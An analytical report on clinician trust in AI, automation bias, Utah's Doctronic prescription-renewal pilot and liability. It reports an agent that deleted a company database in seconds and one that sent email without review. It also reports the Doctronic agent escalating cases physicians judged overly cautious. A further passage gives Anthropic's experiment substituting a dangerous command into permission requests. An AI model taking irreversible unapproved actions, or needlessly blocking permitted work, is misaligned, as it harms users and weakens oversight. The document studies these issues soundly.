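Suppose a group of clinicians all use an agent that handles 98% of cases well, and its failures are independent of one another. After 10 cases each, about 18% of the clinicians will have seen at least one failure (1 − 0.98¹⁰). In their experience, the agent fails at least 10% of the time, which is at least five times the true rate. After 50 cases each, about 36% will still have seen no failures (0.98⁵⁰), and some of them will conclude that the agent doesn't make mistakes. Clinicians who see a failure within 10 cases are likely to drift towards disuse, and those who see none in 50 are likely to drift towards misuse.

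A surprise about an agent's autonomy may reasonably change trust more than an ordinary mistake does. An email sent without review may show how the agent treats every email, whereas a wrong date in one letter is weak evidence about the next letter. In Pochampally and colleagues' study, students trusted the agent less on the email task than on the others. The surprise seems to have affected their trust in the agent on that task more than their trust in it as a whole, which is roughly what calibration requires.

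The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality defines automation complacency as the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially when they are highly reliable. Better agents make this harder to avoid because reviewers get very little practice at catching errors. A reviewer sees an error about once in 50 drafts if the agent fails 2% of the time, but only about once in 1,000 if it fails 0.1% of the time.

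Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked with the company's coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

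These figures probably overstate how careless programmers are with their own projects, since the testers had no code of their own to lose. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers from the start, in which case fatigue would not explain the whole decline. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish the results, because it was replacing manual approval with an automated check. Still, even at the early refusal rate, about five in six testers approved a dangerous command when reading it was their only protection.

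### What clinicians want before they trust AI

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 intensive care and emergency clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta between February and April 2025 about AI that gives advice. 79% agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases their trust, but only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

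The clinicians' trust also depended on the patient. Three quarters would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, compared with 47% for a deteriorating patient and 44% for a critically ill patient in intensive care. An error does more harm when the patient is critically ill, so a clinician could sensibly demand more of the same tool even without thinking it less accurate for sicker patients. Complex decisions, however, may make clinicians more open to AI advice. When five of them discussed an invented case of septic shock, they were more open to advice on difficult choices, such as which drug to use to raise blood pressure, than on routine ones, such as the first fluids.

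Darla and colleagues also showed 11 clinicians pairs of mock alerts. Eight preferred the version that did not mention AI, and some said they were tired of the term. The pairs differed in several ways, so the mention of AI may not explain the preference. But leaving it out would make calibration harder, because clinicians who don't know that a recommendation came from AI cannot adjust how carefully they check it.

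*Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals from eight institutions, held between November 2025 and February 2026. Participants would trust AI advice only if someone had validated the system locally, their institution endorsed it, its reasoning was transparent, and it was clear who was accountable. They worried about errors that the system presents confidently, and about interactions between medicines, including herbal ones. A system that performed well in another country may not have been tested on the remedies that patients in Jordan take.

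Local validation also helps because one clinician sees too few cases to estimate an agent's failure rate reliably. If the rate is 2%, a clinician who sees 50 cases should expect one failure but may easily see none or three. Twenty such clinicians who pool their records have 1,000 cases and should expect about 20 failures, enough to estimate the rate and to notice if most involve one kind of patient. A hospital that shares this record gives its staff a much better basis for trust than their own memories.

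Neither study followed anyone's trust over time. Most of the Atlanta respondents had not used AI in their clinical work, and some of the Jordanian participants described tools they expected in the future. The results therefore show what clinicians think would earn their trust, but their behaviour with a working system may differ.

### When the advice is wrong

Experiments have directly tested automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. With each image, they saw a suggested category on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first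 10 suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The experiment cannot show how much the 10 correct suggestions contributed to these errors, because every radiologist saw them. The figures also don't predict error rates in a hospital, because a hospital would soon stop using a product that was wrong on 30% of images.

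Training does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

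Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), averaged over all six cases. If the errors affected scores only on the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases would be about 28 points. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial did not test whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

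The study also doesn't show how much of the gap was due to automation bias. The comparison group had a correct answer available for every case, so the other group may have scored lower partly because it lacked that help. To separate the two effects, researchers need to know how physicians would do with no advice.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, compared physicians' diagnoses with and without access to an AI system's suggestions. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose conditions were deliberately hard to diagnose. In some consultations, the physicians could see the system's suggestions as the conversation went on. In the others, the system produced suggestions but did not show them. When the system's main suggestion was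 wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not.

The second figure matters because some cases mislead doctors and AI alike, so a doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion is not always deferring to the machine. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the suggestion's influence, though in a study this small it could be due to chance. Overall, the system improved the physicians' diagnoses. They listed the correct condition among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without it, though consultations with AI took about 11% longer. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the system, so an independent replication would be valuable. The general pattern is still plausible, because a tool can cause some new errors and prevent more than it causes. Evidence of automation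 bias alone is therefore not a sufficient reason to reject a tool.

### Do explanations and warnings help?

Explanations should make AI more acceptable if, as 79% of acute care clinicians say, understanding an output increases their trust. They may not improve checking, however. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. One group had no AI. Each of the other groups saw either a GPT-4 diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with short reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

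The group that saw step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify errors, but their figures on wrong advice give this only limited support. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the model's diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the plain answer. With the list of five diagnoses, they gave the top one 80.0% of the time. The list may have made its first item seem better considered than it was, even though offering alternatives seems to invite a second look.

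Warnings about particular cases look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers put serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians saw the advice alone. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

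The cues help with calibration in Lee and See's sense because they vary from case to case and direct attention to the advice that most needs it. However, the traffic light is also automated, so if all three models shared ChatGPT's mistake, a green light would give a physician another reason to accept it. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it cannot show which helped.

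Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner and more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. The researchers consider this compelling evidence against direct copying. It is weaker evidence that physicians checked the assessments, because if the chatbot was usually right, the notes would look much the same whether or not they did. Planting errors in the assessments could show whether physicians were checking, but researchers can hardly do that in a trial with real patients.

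### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code, a programming agent, between late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval for all actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and this share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

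Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. New users, with around 10 sessions, stopped it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.) Anthropic's explanation for the combination is that beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

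This explanation is reasonable, but others are possible. Some beginners may not have found the setting yet. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. People who distrust the agent may give up long before their 750th session, so those who remain may have been more willing to delegate from the start. The study compares users at different stages and does not show that the average person's trust grew.

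Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than safety. The most common reason, in 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching an agent works well when a task goes wrong gradually over ten minutes, but badly when the damage comes from a single irreversible command, such as the one that deleted PocketOS's database in about nine seconds.

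Approving each step is also a weak safeguard if people do it by reflex. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission to take an action but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. Plans probably need changing more often than individual commands do, so the difference doesn't prove that users read plans more carefully. But approving a plan is a single decision about the whole task, which may hold a user's attention better than repeated requests to run commands.

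Anthropic warns that other fields may not follow the same path. A programmer can test an agent's code by running it, but a doctor has no such test for a referral, and judging one may take as much expertise as writing it. Supervision would also be different in a clinic, where an agent might arrange one patient's follow-up over several weeks while the doctor sees hundreds of others. The German nurse who expected never to feel finished at the end of a shift was imagining this kind of supervision.

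### Can checking skills fade?

Even an attentive reviewer needs to be able to recognise a mistake. AHRQ describes deskilling as a decline in a clinician's ability to do a task independently after long reliance on automation. It also mentions the generation effect, in which people remember information better if they produced it themselves. A doctor who lets software write her notes may remember less about the patient and so have less to check the next draft against.

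The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In an observational study discussed in Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked at whether doctors who get used to AI do worse without it. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

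The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed between the two periods. It is also unclear whether the doctors lost a skill or a habit, though the immediate effect on patients is the same. Someone used to software that highlights suspicious tissue may search the screen less actively when the software is off. This change could happen within months and might be quick to reverse, whereas a loss of skill would need retraining.

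Other researchers are more optimistic. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls its results a reassuring signal. Doctors could plausibly learn from software that points out growths they would have missed. A decline in doctors' skills could also have causes other than AI. An intensive care physician interviewed by Darla and colleagues thought their own examination skills were already weaker than those of earlier generations.

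An agent that acts could have a larger effect on skills than one that points things out. A colonoscopist using a detection aid still handles the camera and looks at every image, so some practice continues. A clinician whose agent arranges all routine follow-up might go months without choosing an interval for a repeat scan, and would then have to judge the cases the agent hands back, which are likely to be the difficult ones. This is an inference from how skills work in general, since the colonoscopy studies concern only a detection aid.

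### Who loses trust when an expert makes a mistake

Patients also form opinions when they watch a professional work with AI. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 lay people to imagine having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg, then showed them a video of the procedure. The technician made either two errors or none. In one version, he checked his work against a reference book. In another, he asked an AI system for help, and in a third, the AI monitored the scan continuously and gave feedback without being asked. Every error was corrected, and every scan succeeded.

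Kim and colleagues combined the results with those of an earlier experiment on academic advisers, for a total of 323 participants. Errors by the human expert lowered all eight ratings of that expert, including general trust and willingness to use the same person again. Those errors had no significant effect on trust in the AI, or in the human and AI as a team. The researchers did not test whether the loss of trust was significantly larger for the human than for the AI, so the contrast is only suggestive.

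The way the AI took part also affected how participants in the medical experiment rated the technician's expertise. They rated it highest when the AI monitored him automatically (5.71, compared with 4.99 when he asked for its help and 4.61 when he used the book). Constant monitoring seems to have improved his image, while asking the AI for help did not reliably change his rating compared with using the book.

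Professionals may lose a patient's trust over a mistake that the AI caught in time. This gives them a reason to check their own work, and perhaps also to prefer that the AI correct them where the patient cannot hear. The AI in the experiment was always right by design, so the results do not cover cases where an agent makes a mistake and the professional misses it. The participants were lay people watching a video, so their reactions do not show how a doctor's own trust changes after a colleague or an agent makes a mistake.

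### Do trust and adoption move together?

The small amount of direct evidence suggests that experience with an agent is only loosely related to trust. In Darla and colleagues' survey, 10 of the 13 emergency clinicians had used AI in practice, compared with 12 of the 39 in intensive care, yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted it with a stable patient. Across the whole sample, trust did not clearly differ between people who had used AI and people who had not. Twelve of the 22 users named a lack of trust in its recommendations as a barrier to adoption, so at least some clinicians use tools that they or their colleagues do not fully trust. A moderate link between trust and use could easily have gone undetected in a sample this small.

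Trust can also exist without use. For instance, most of the British GPs who had stopped using an AI scribe intended to go back to one. Among programmers, delegation rises with use, but Anthropic recorded what people did, not how they felt. Some users turn on automatic approval only to avoid the agent's requests for permission. A hospital could therefore be wrong to read high usage as a sign of trust, or high trust as a sign of safety.

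The medical trials described here all tested advice (A1 on Liu and Liu's clinical scale) rather than action. Automation bias might be worse with an order that is ready to sign (A2), because accepting it takes little effort, or milder, because signing an order feels more serious than agreeing with a suggestion. At A3, any bias would affect the original decision to delegate and the review after the action. Anthropic's testers did approve proposed actions, but these were computer commands in a test environment. A trial could partly settle this by giving physicians the same flawed recommendations, half as advice and half as orders ready to sign.

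## What happened when Utah let an AI agent renew prescriptions?

Since January 2026, an AI agent has been preparing prescription renewals for patients in Utah, and the doctors who review its work have mostly agreed with it. Doctronic, the company that built the agent, wants it to eventually renew prescriptions without prior approval, but seven months into the pilot, a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Members of the state's medical licensing board, who say they heard about the pilot only after it had started, have asked the state to suspend it.

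### What the state waived

Only licensed professionals may normally prescribe drugs in the United States. Since 2024, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been able to waive particular state rules for a company for a limited time, so that the state can test the company's product under supervision. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic. Both sides signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. The agreement lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and either side can end it at any time.

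Under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not take action against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals. It also won't discipline a Doctronic clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. Once the agent works without prior approval, a prescription could therefore carry the name of a doctor who has never looked at the case. Federal law still applies, and patients can still sue.

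The agreement lists 192 eligible drugs. Most are common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, but the list ranges from melatonin to blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, which have a risk of abuse, and injected drugs. The agent can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

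### From request to pharmacy

A patient who wants a renewal creates a free account on Doctronic's website, learns that they are dealing with AI, and proves their identity through an outside service. They then photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the name, drug and dose and checks them against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.

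The agent then interviews the patient by chat. It asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and what else the patient takes, as well as about side effects, allergies, recent changes in health and any laboratory tests that were due. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the agent recommends renewal. If the case is complex, falls outside the guidelines or contains conflicting information, the agent must escalate it to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a human reviewer at any point, and pharmacists see that the renewal came from an AI system.

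The physicians who review and take over cases work for Doctronic. The doctor who first prescribed the drug has no part in the process.

### From approval to sampling

The agreement divides the pilot into three phases, which move from approval before action to review after action.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Level on Liu and Liu's clinical scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | A2 |
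| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards | A3 |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | A3 |

The signed agreement requires physicians to review every decision in phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company checks only 10% of cases in that phase, but the agreement is the better authority. Sampling starts in phase three, so the 10% figure probably applies to that phase.

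If one renewal in 100 were wrong and each patient had one renewal, phase two would have about 10 wrong renewals. Physicians who reviewed every case could catch all 10, but those who reviewed a tenth of the cases would see only one on average. Timing also matters, because a doctor who spots a mistake the next day can phone the patient before they have taken many tablets, whereas a monthly review might come after most of a 30-day supply is gone.

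### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time and otherwise wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Physicians thought 69% of escalations were appropriate and 31% were too cautious.

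These percentages have different denominators, so they are easier to compare as shares of all cases.

| What happened | Calculation | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| The agent recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 72% × 91% | 65.5% |
| The agent recommended renewal but the first physician wanted more information | 72% × 9% | 6.5% |
| The agent escalated and the physician agreed | 28% × 69% | 19.3% |
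| The agent escalated but the physician found this overly cautious | 28% × 31% | 8.7% |

The first physician and the agent agreed in about 85% of cases. When they disagreed, the physician found the agent too cautious slightly more often than too ready to renew.

Too much caution does little harm in phase one, because a physician looks at every case anyway. It would matter more in phase three, when each unneeded escalation would take up a doctor's time and make a patient wait. The state's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If the company could remove only the unneeded escalations, the agent would hand over about 19% of cases instead of 28%. In practice, a looser threshold would probably also let the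 agent approve some cases that a doctor should see.

### How 91% became 97%

When the first physician wanted more information before renewing, a second physician reviewed the case. Doctronic reports that in 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate on the information the agent had gathered. Both wanted more information in the other 3%. If these are shares of the recommended renewals, as they seem to be, the second physician agreed with the agent in about two thirds of the disputed cases, and both physicians wanted more information in about 2% of all cases.

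A second opinion is useful here because doctors often disagree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as they agreed among themselves. But the second review covered only the renewals that the first physician had questioned, so it could only raise the agent's score. A second physician might also have questioned some of the 91% that the first had accepted. If a renewal counted as appropriate only when both physicians accepted it, the score could not be higher than 91%.

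### Why the results are tentative

The sample was small. If it had 250 cases, for example, about 180 would have been recommended renewals, and the true rate of agreement on those could plausibly be from 86% to 95%.

The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, who may have wanted the pilot to succeed. Even a neutral reviewer might have favored the agent's answer, because doctors in the automation bias experiments often accepted wrong advice. In a fairer test, outside physicians would decide each case before seeing the agent's recommendation.

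A more basic problem is that reviewers judged each renewal on the information the agent had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a stomach ulcer, the agent and both physicians could agree on an unsafe renewal. Agreement is therefore a better measure of the agent's reasoning than of its ability to gather the information it needs.

The pilot's safety record is encouraging but has similar limits. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of AI Policy wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk in the disagreements it reported as minor to moderate at worst. An outside team that deliberately tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. Because a physician approved every renewal, this record covers the agent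 and physicians working together, and the agent might do worse alone. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, most of which it planned to measure in later phases.

Doctronic had little evidence about renewals before the launch. Its proposal to the state relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or telephone, in which the company's own researchers found that the agent's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Utah should have asked for data on renewals before the launch rather than after.

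### The licensing board objects

Alan Smith, who chairs the Utah Medical Licensing Board, says that he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from news reports in January. Their letter of protest is dated 20 April, although Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, dates it to March. The board recommended that the state suspend the programme immediately, pending further discussion (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, because a doctor has to look for side effects and new drug interactions and check that the treatment still works. Without that assessment, the board warned, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

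Smith gave Perrone the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops an ulcer or another cause of internal bleeding. He said he often finds that a patient's medical situation has changed after six months.

The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials acknowledged that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter but refused to suspend the pilot, since a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. They said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They also noted that the board's role is advisory, and invited it to review the pilot's data and help assess future proposals. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*, a Doctronic spokesperson said that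 the company was following the process as designed and that physicians would stay involved throughout.

In their letter, the officials also complained that the board had acted outside a public meeting. The board addressed this on 21 May by voting unanimously in public to ratify its own letter, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). At the same meeting, two members explained why they had not signed. William Hamilton, the physician who moved to ratify the letter, said he appreciated the integration of AI but was concerned about how the state had gone about it.

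Other organisations supported the board to varying degrees. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, backed the call for a suspension, while the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI, told Perrone that opposition to medical AI comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. Doctors have an economic interest in who may prescribe, but that doesn't make Smith's point about blood thinners wrong.

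### Is a patient's account enough?

The main medical disagreement is about how much patient information the agent needs. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not their recent blood tests, blood pressure readings or hospital notes. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), published in May, considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain the patient's full health record before each renewal.

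Its main argument against such a rule is that ordinary care often doesn't meet the same standard. Clinicians covering for colleagues may approve a queue of renewal requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills from their own records without the prescriber's permission. A strict rule would also exclude some of the people the pilot could help most. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

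The comparison with ordinary care is fair but limited. The memorandum acknowledges that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot targets, because kidney function, blood pressure and mood can all change between renewals. A local pharmacist may also know the customer, and an emergency refill is only a temporary measure. As a compromise, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and document their reasons if they decline both.

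### What changed after the complaint

The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding checks for several other drugs. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the agent would ask about bleeding, certain neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and planned procedures. If the patient answered "yes" to any question, the agent would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician after about 90 days and every six months after that, with current laboratory results on file. The office proposed similar checks for steroids and the diuretic chlorthalidone.

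These proposals seem inconsistent with the memorandum's statement that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. They also suggest that the board's objections were useful. Clinical experts had reviewed the list before launch, but the office reconsidered these drugs after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticised them.

Perrone reports that the state removed several drugs in response to safety concerns, whereas the state's slides mention only one. This is probably because the pre-launch reviewers had already taken several drugs off the list, and only flecainide was removed later. The slides also list better access to health records, clearer terms on liability and an independent evaluation as improvements to the pilot.

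The Utah Medical Board and the AI office discussed the pilots at length with outside experts on 18 June. The board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for that day record that board member James Sutton said the state had begun by asking "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this". The office's director, Zach Boyd, later told Fierce Healthcare that his office and the board had set up a joint working group.

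Cooperation has not settled Sutton's question. In its slides, the state asks the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. This gives doctors more influence over each pilot but does not reopen the decision to have pilots.

### New prescriptions and new companies

In October 2026, Utah expanded the programme from renewals to new prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments to adults. The app chooses from a set of pre-approved treatments using photographs of the face and structured medical information. It prescribes only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and does not handle severe acne.

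Nolla's pilot follows the same pattern as Doctronic's but with fewer patients. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a sample every week.

A first prescription is riskier than a renewal in one respect, because no doctor has yet judged that the drug suits the patient. But a mistake with an acne cream would usually do less harm than one with a blood thinner. A rule that allowed renewals and banned new prescriptions would not account for this difference.

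The state approved two other pilots at about the same time, and neither had begun by 8 October. August AI will authorise routine renewals, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise and care plans for women. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the three new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review. Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the state's experiment, Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

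Doctronic seems to have moved more slowly than it hoped. In July, Perrone reported that the company expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon. About a month later, its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that there were still "doctors in the loop", and no public account since then shows that phase two has begun. The independent evaluation has no published results either. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the October expansion also includes outside evaluators.

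### Doctors whom nobody consulted

The dispute was partly about which kind of autonomy mattered. The board objected to what the agreement would eventually permit, while the state defended what the agent was doing at the time. The state had a point, since a physician approved every renewal in phase one and a suspension would have prevented little immediate harm. But the agreement already permitted renewals without prior approval, and the board had good reason to object before they started.

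The state had also encouraged people to expect more autonomy than the agent had. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) repeatedly called the system "autonomous" and did not mention that a physician would at first approve every renewal. A doctor who learned about the pilot from this announcement could easily have thought the agent was already working alone.

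Utah consulted doctors of its own choosing but left out the state medical board, which advises it on licensing. Private expert review can improve a plan, but other doctors still don't learn of the plan or get a chance to object. The omission is especially odd because the signed agreement provided for sharing the pilot's results with the board. According to Smith, board members did not hear of the pilot until more than two months after the signing.

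It is less clear that earlier consultation would have prevented the conflict. Nolla worked with the medical board before its launch, but its pilot involves milder drugs, so a calmer reception would not prove that consultation was the reason. Some board members might have opposed Doctronic's pilot no matter how early they heard about it. With earlier consultation, though, the board could have raised the problem with flecainide before any patient could renew it.

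Even full consultation with the board would not solve the problem for a patient's own doctor. Suppose a GP prescribes a blood pressure drug for only three months because she wants a blood test to check the patient's kidneys before continuing. She expects the patient to return when the tablets run out. Instead, the patient renews the prescription through Doctronic, truthfully reports feeling well, and doesn't mention the test, which nobody explained to them. The agent has followed its rules and a Doctronic physician may have approved the renewal, but the GP's safeguard has failed. Unless someone tells her about the renewal, she will probably assume the patient has stopped taking the drug or found another doctor.

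## Who is responsible when an agent acts outside expectations?

Suppose the GP's patient renews the blood pressure drug through an agent, skips the blood test and suffers kidney damage. The GP neither made nor saw the decision to renew. US law is fairly clear that doctors are responsible for an agent's work when they approve it, but it is much less settled when no doctor looks at the case. The patient might blame the company that built the agent, the clinic that deployed it, or whoever decided how much it could do alone.

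### Why doctors want to approve what they answer for

Clinicians tend to assume that they will be blamed. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports a British study in which hospital clinicians held mock consultations with actors and had to decide whether to move a patient with diabetes to insulin or advise a pregnant patient to have a caesarean. Each clinician held three consultations, with a different kind of AI support each time. Some versions only presented information, some recommended a treatment, and others dealt with the patient outside the consultation and left the clinician to approve or veto the decision later. The clinicians and actors all agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened.

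Lawton and colleagues warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks". A company that puts a human check at the end of an automated process can shift liability onto the person who does the checking, even if that person had no say in the system's design. The study shows what people believe about liability, not how a court would rule, but that belief is enough to explain why a doctor would want to see an order while she can still stop it. The German clinicians interviewed about agents also expected to remain responsible for the actions they handed over.

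Approval also exposes the doctor to legal risk, because her signature is evidence that she accepted the order, even if she had only twenty seconds to read it.

### The double bind

To win a malpractice case in the United States, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and caused an injury by doing so. The standard is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done in the same circumstances. A patient could blame a doctor for following bad AI advice or for ignoring good AI advice.

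Suppose a guideline recommends another CT in six months for a small lung nodule, but an AI system recommends a biopsy now.

| | The nodule is harmless | The nodule is cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor follows the AI and orders a biopsy | If the biopsy injures the patient, the doctor departed from the guideline on a machine's advice | The patient gets early treatment and has no reason to sue |
| The doctor follows the guideline and waits | The patient avoids an unnecessary procedure | If the cancer spreads, the record shows that the doctor ignored a correct warning |

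At present, a doctor takes a greater legal risk by ordering the biopsy than by waiting. She has a good defence for waiting, even if she turns out to be wrong, because most of her colleagues would have done the same. If she orders the biopsy, she has to justify departing from the guideline, and the software's recommendation is a poor justification if she cannot explain it. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway, which protects them but loses the benefit of the AI's advice when it is better than their own judgement.

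The balance could shift as AI use becomes common. More than 80% of US physicians now use AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023 (Pennic, 2026, *AMA Survey*). Much of that use is probably paperwork, which does not change the standard of care for a lung nodule. But if most competent radiologists come to check their scans with AI, a radiologist who does not could fall below the standard, and nobody can tell doctors in advance when that will happen.

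Agents may also worsen this dilemma by keeping detailed logs. A patient's lawyer could find every draft order that the doctor rejected, and perhaps how many seconds she spent on each one she approved.

### When no doctor sees the case

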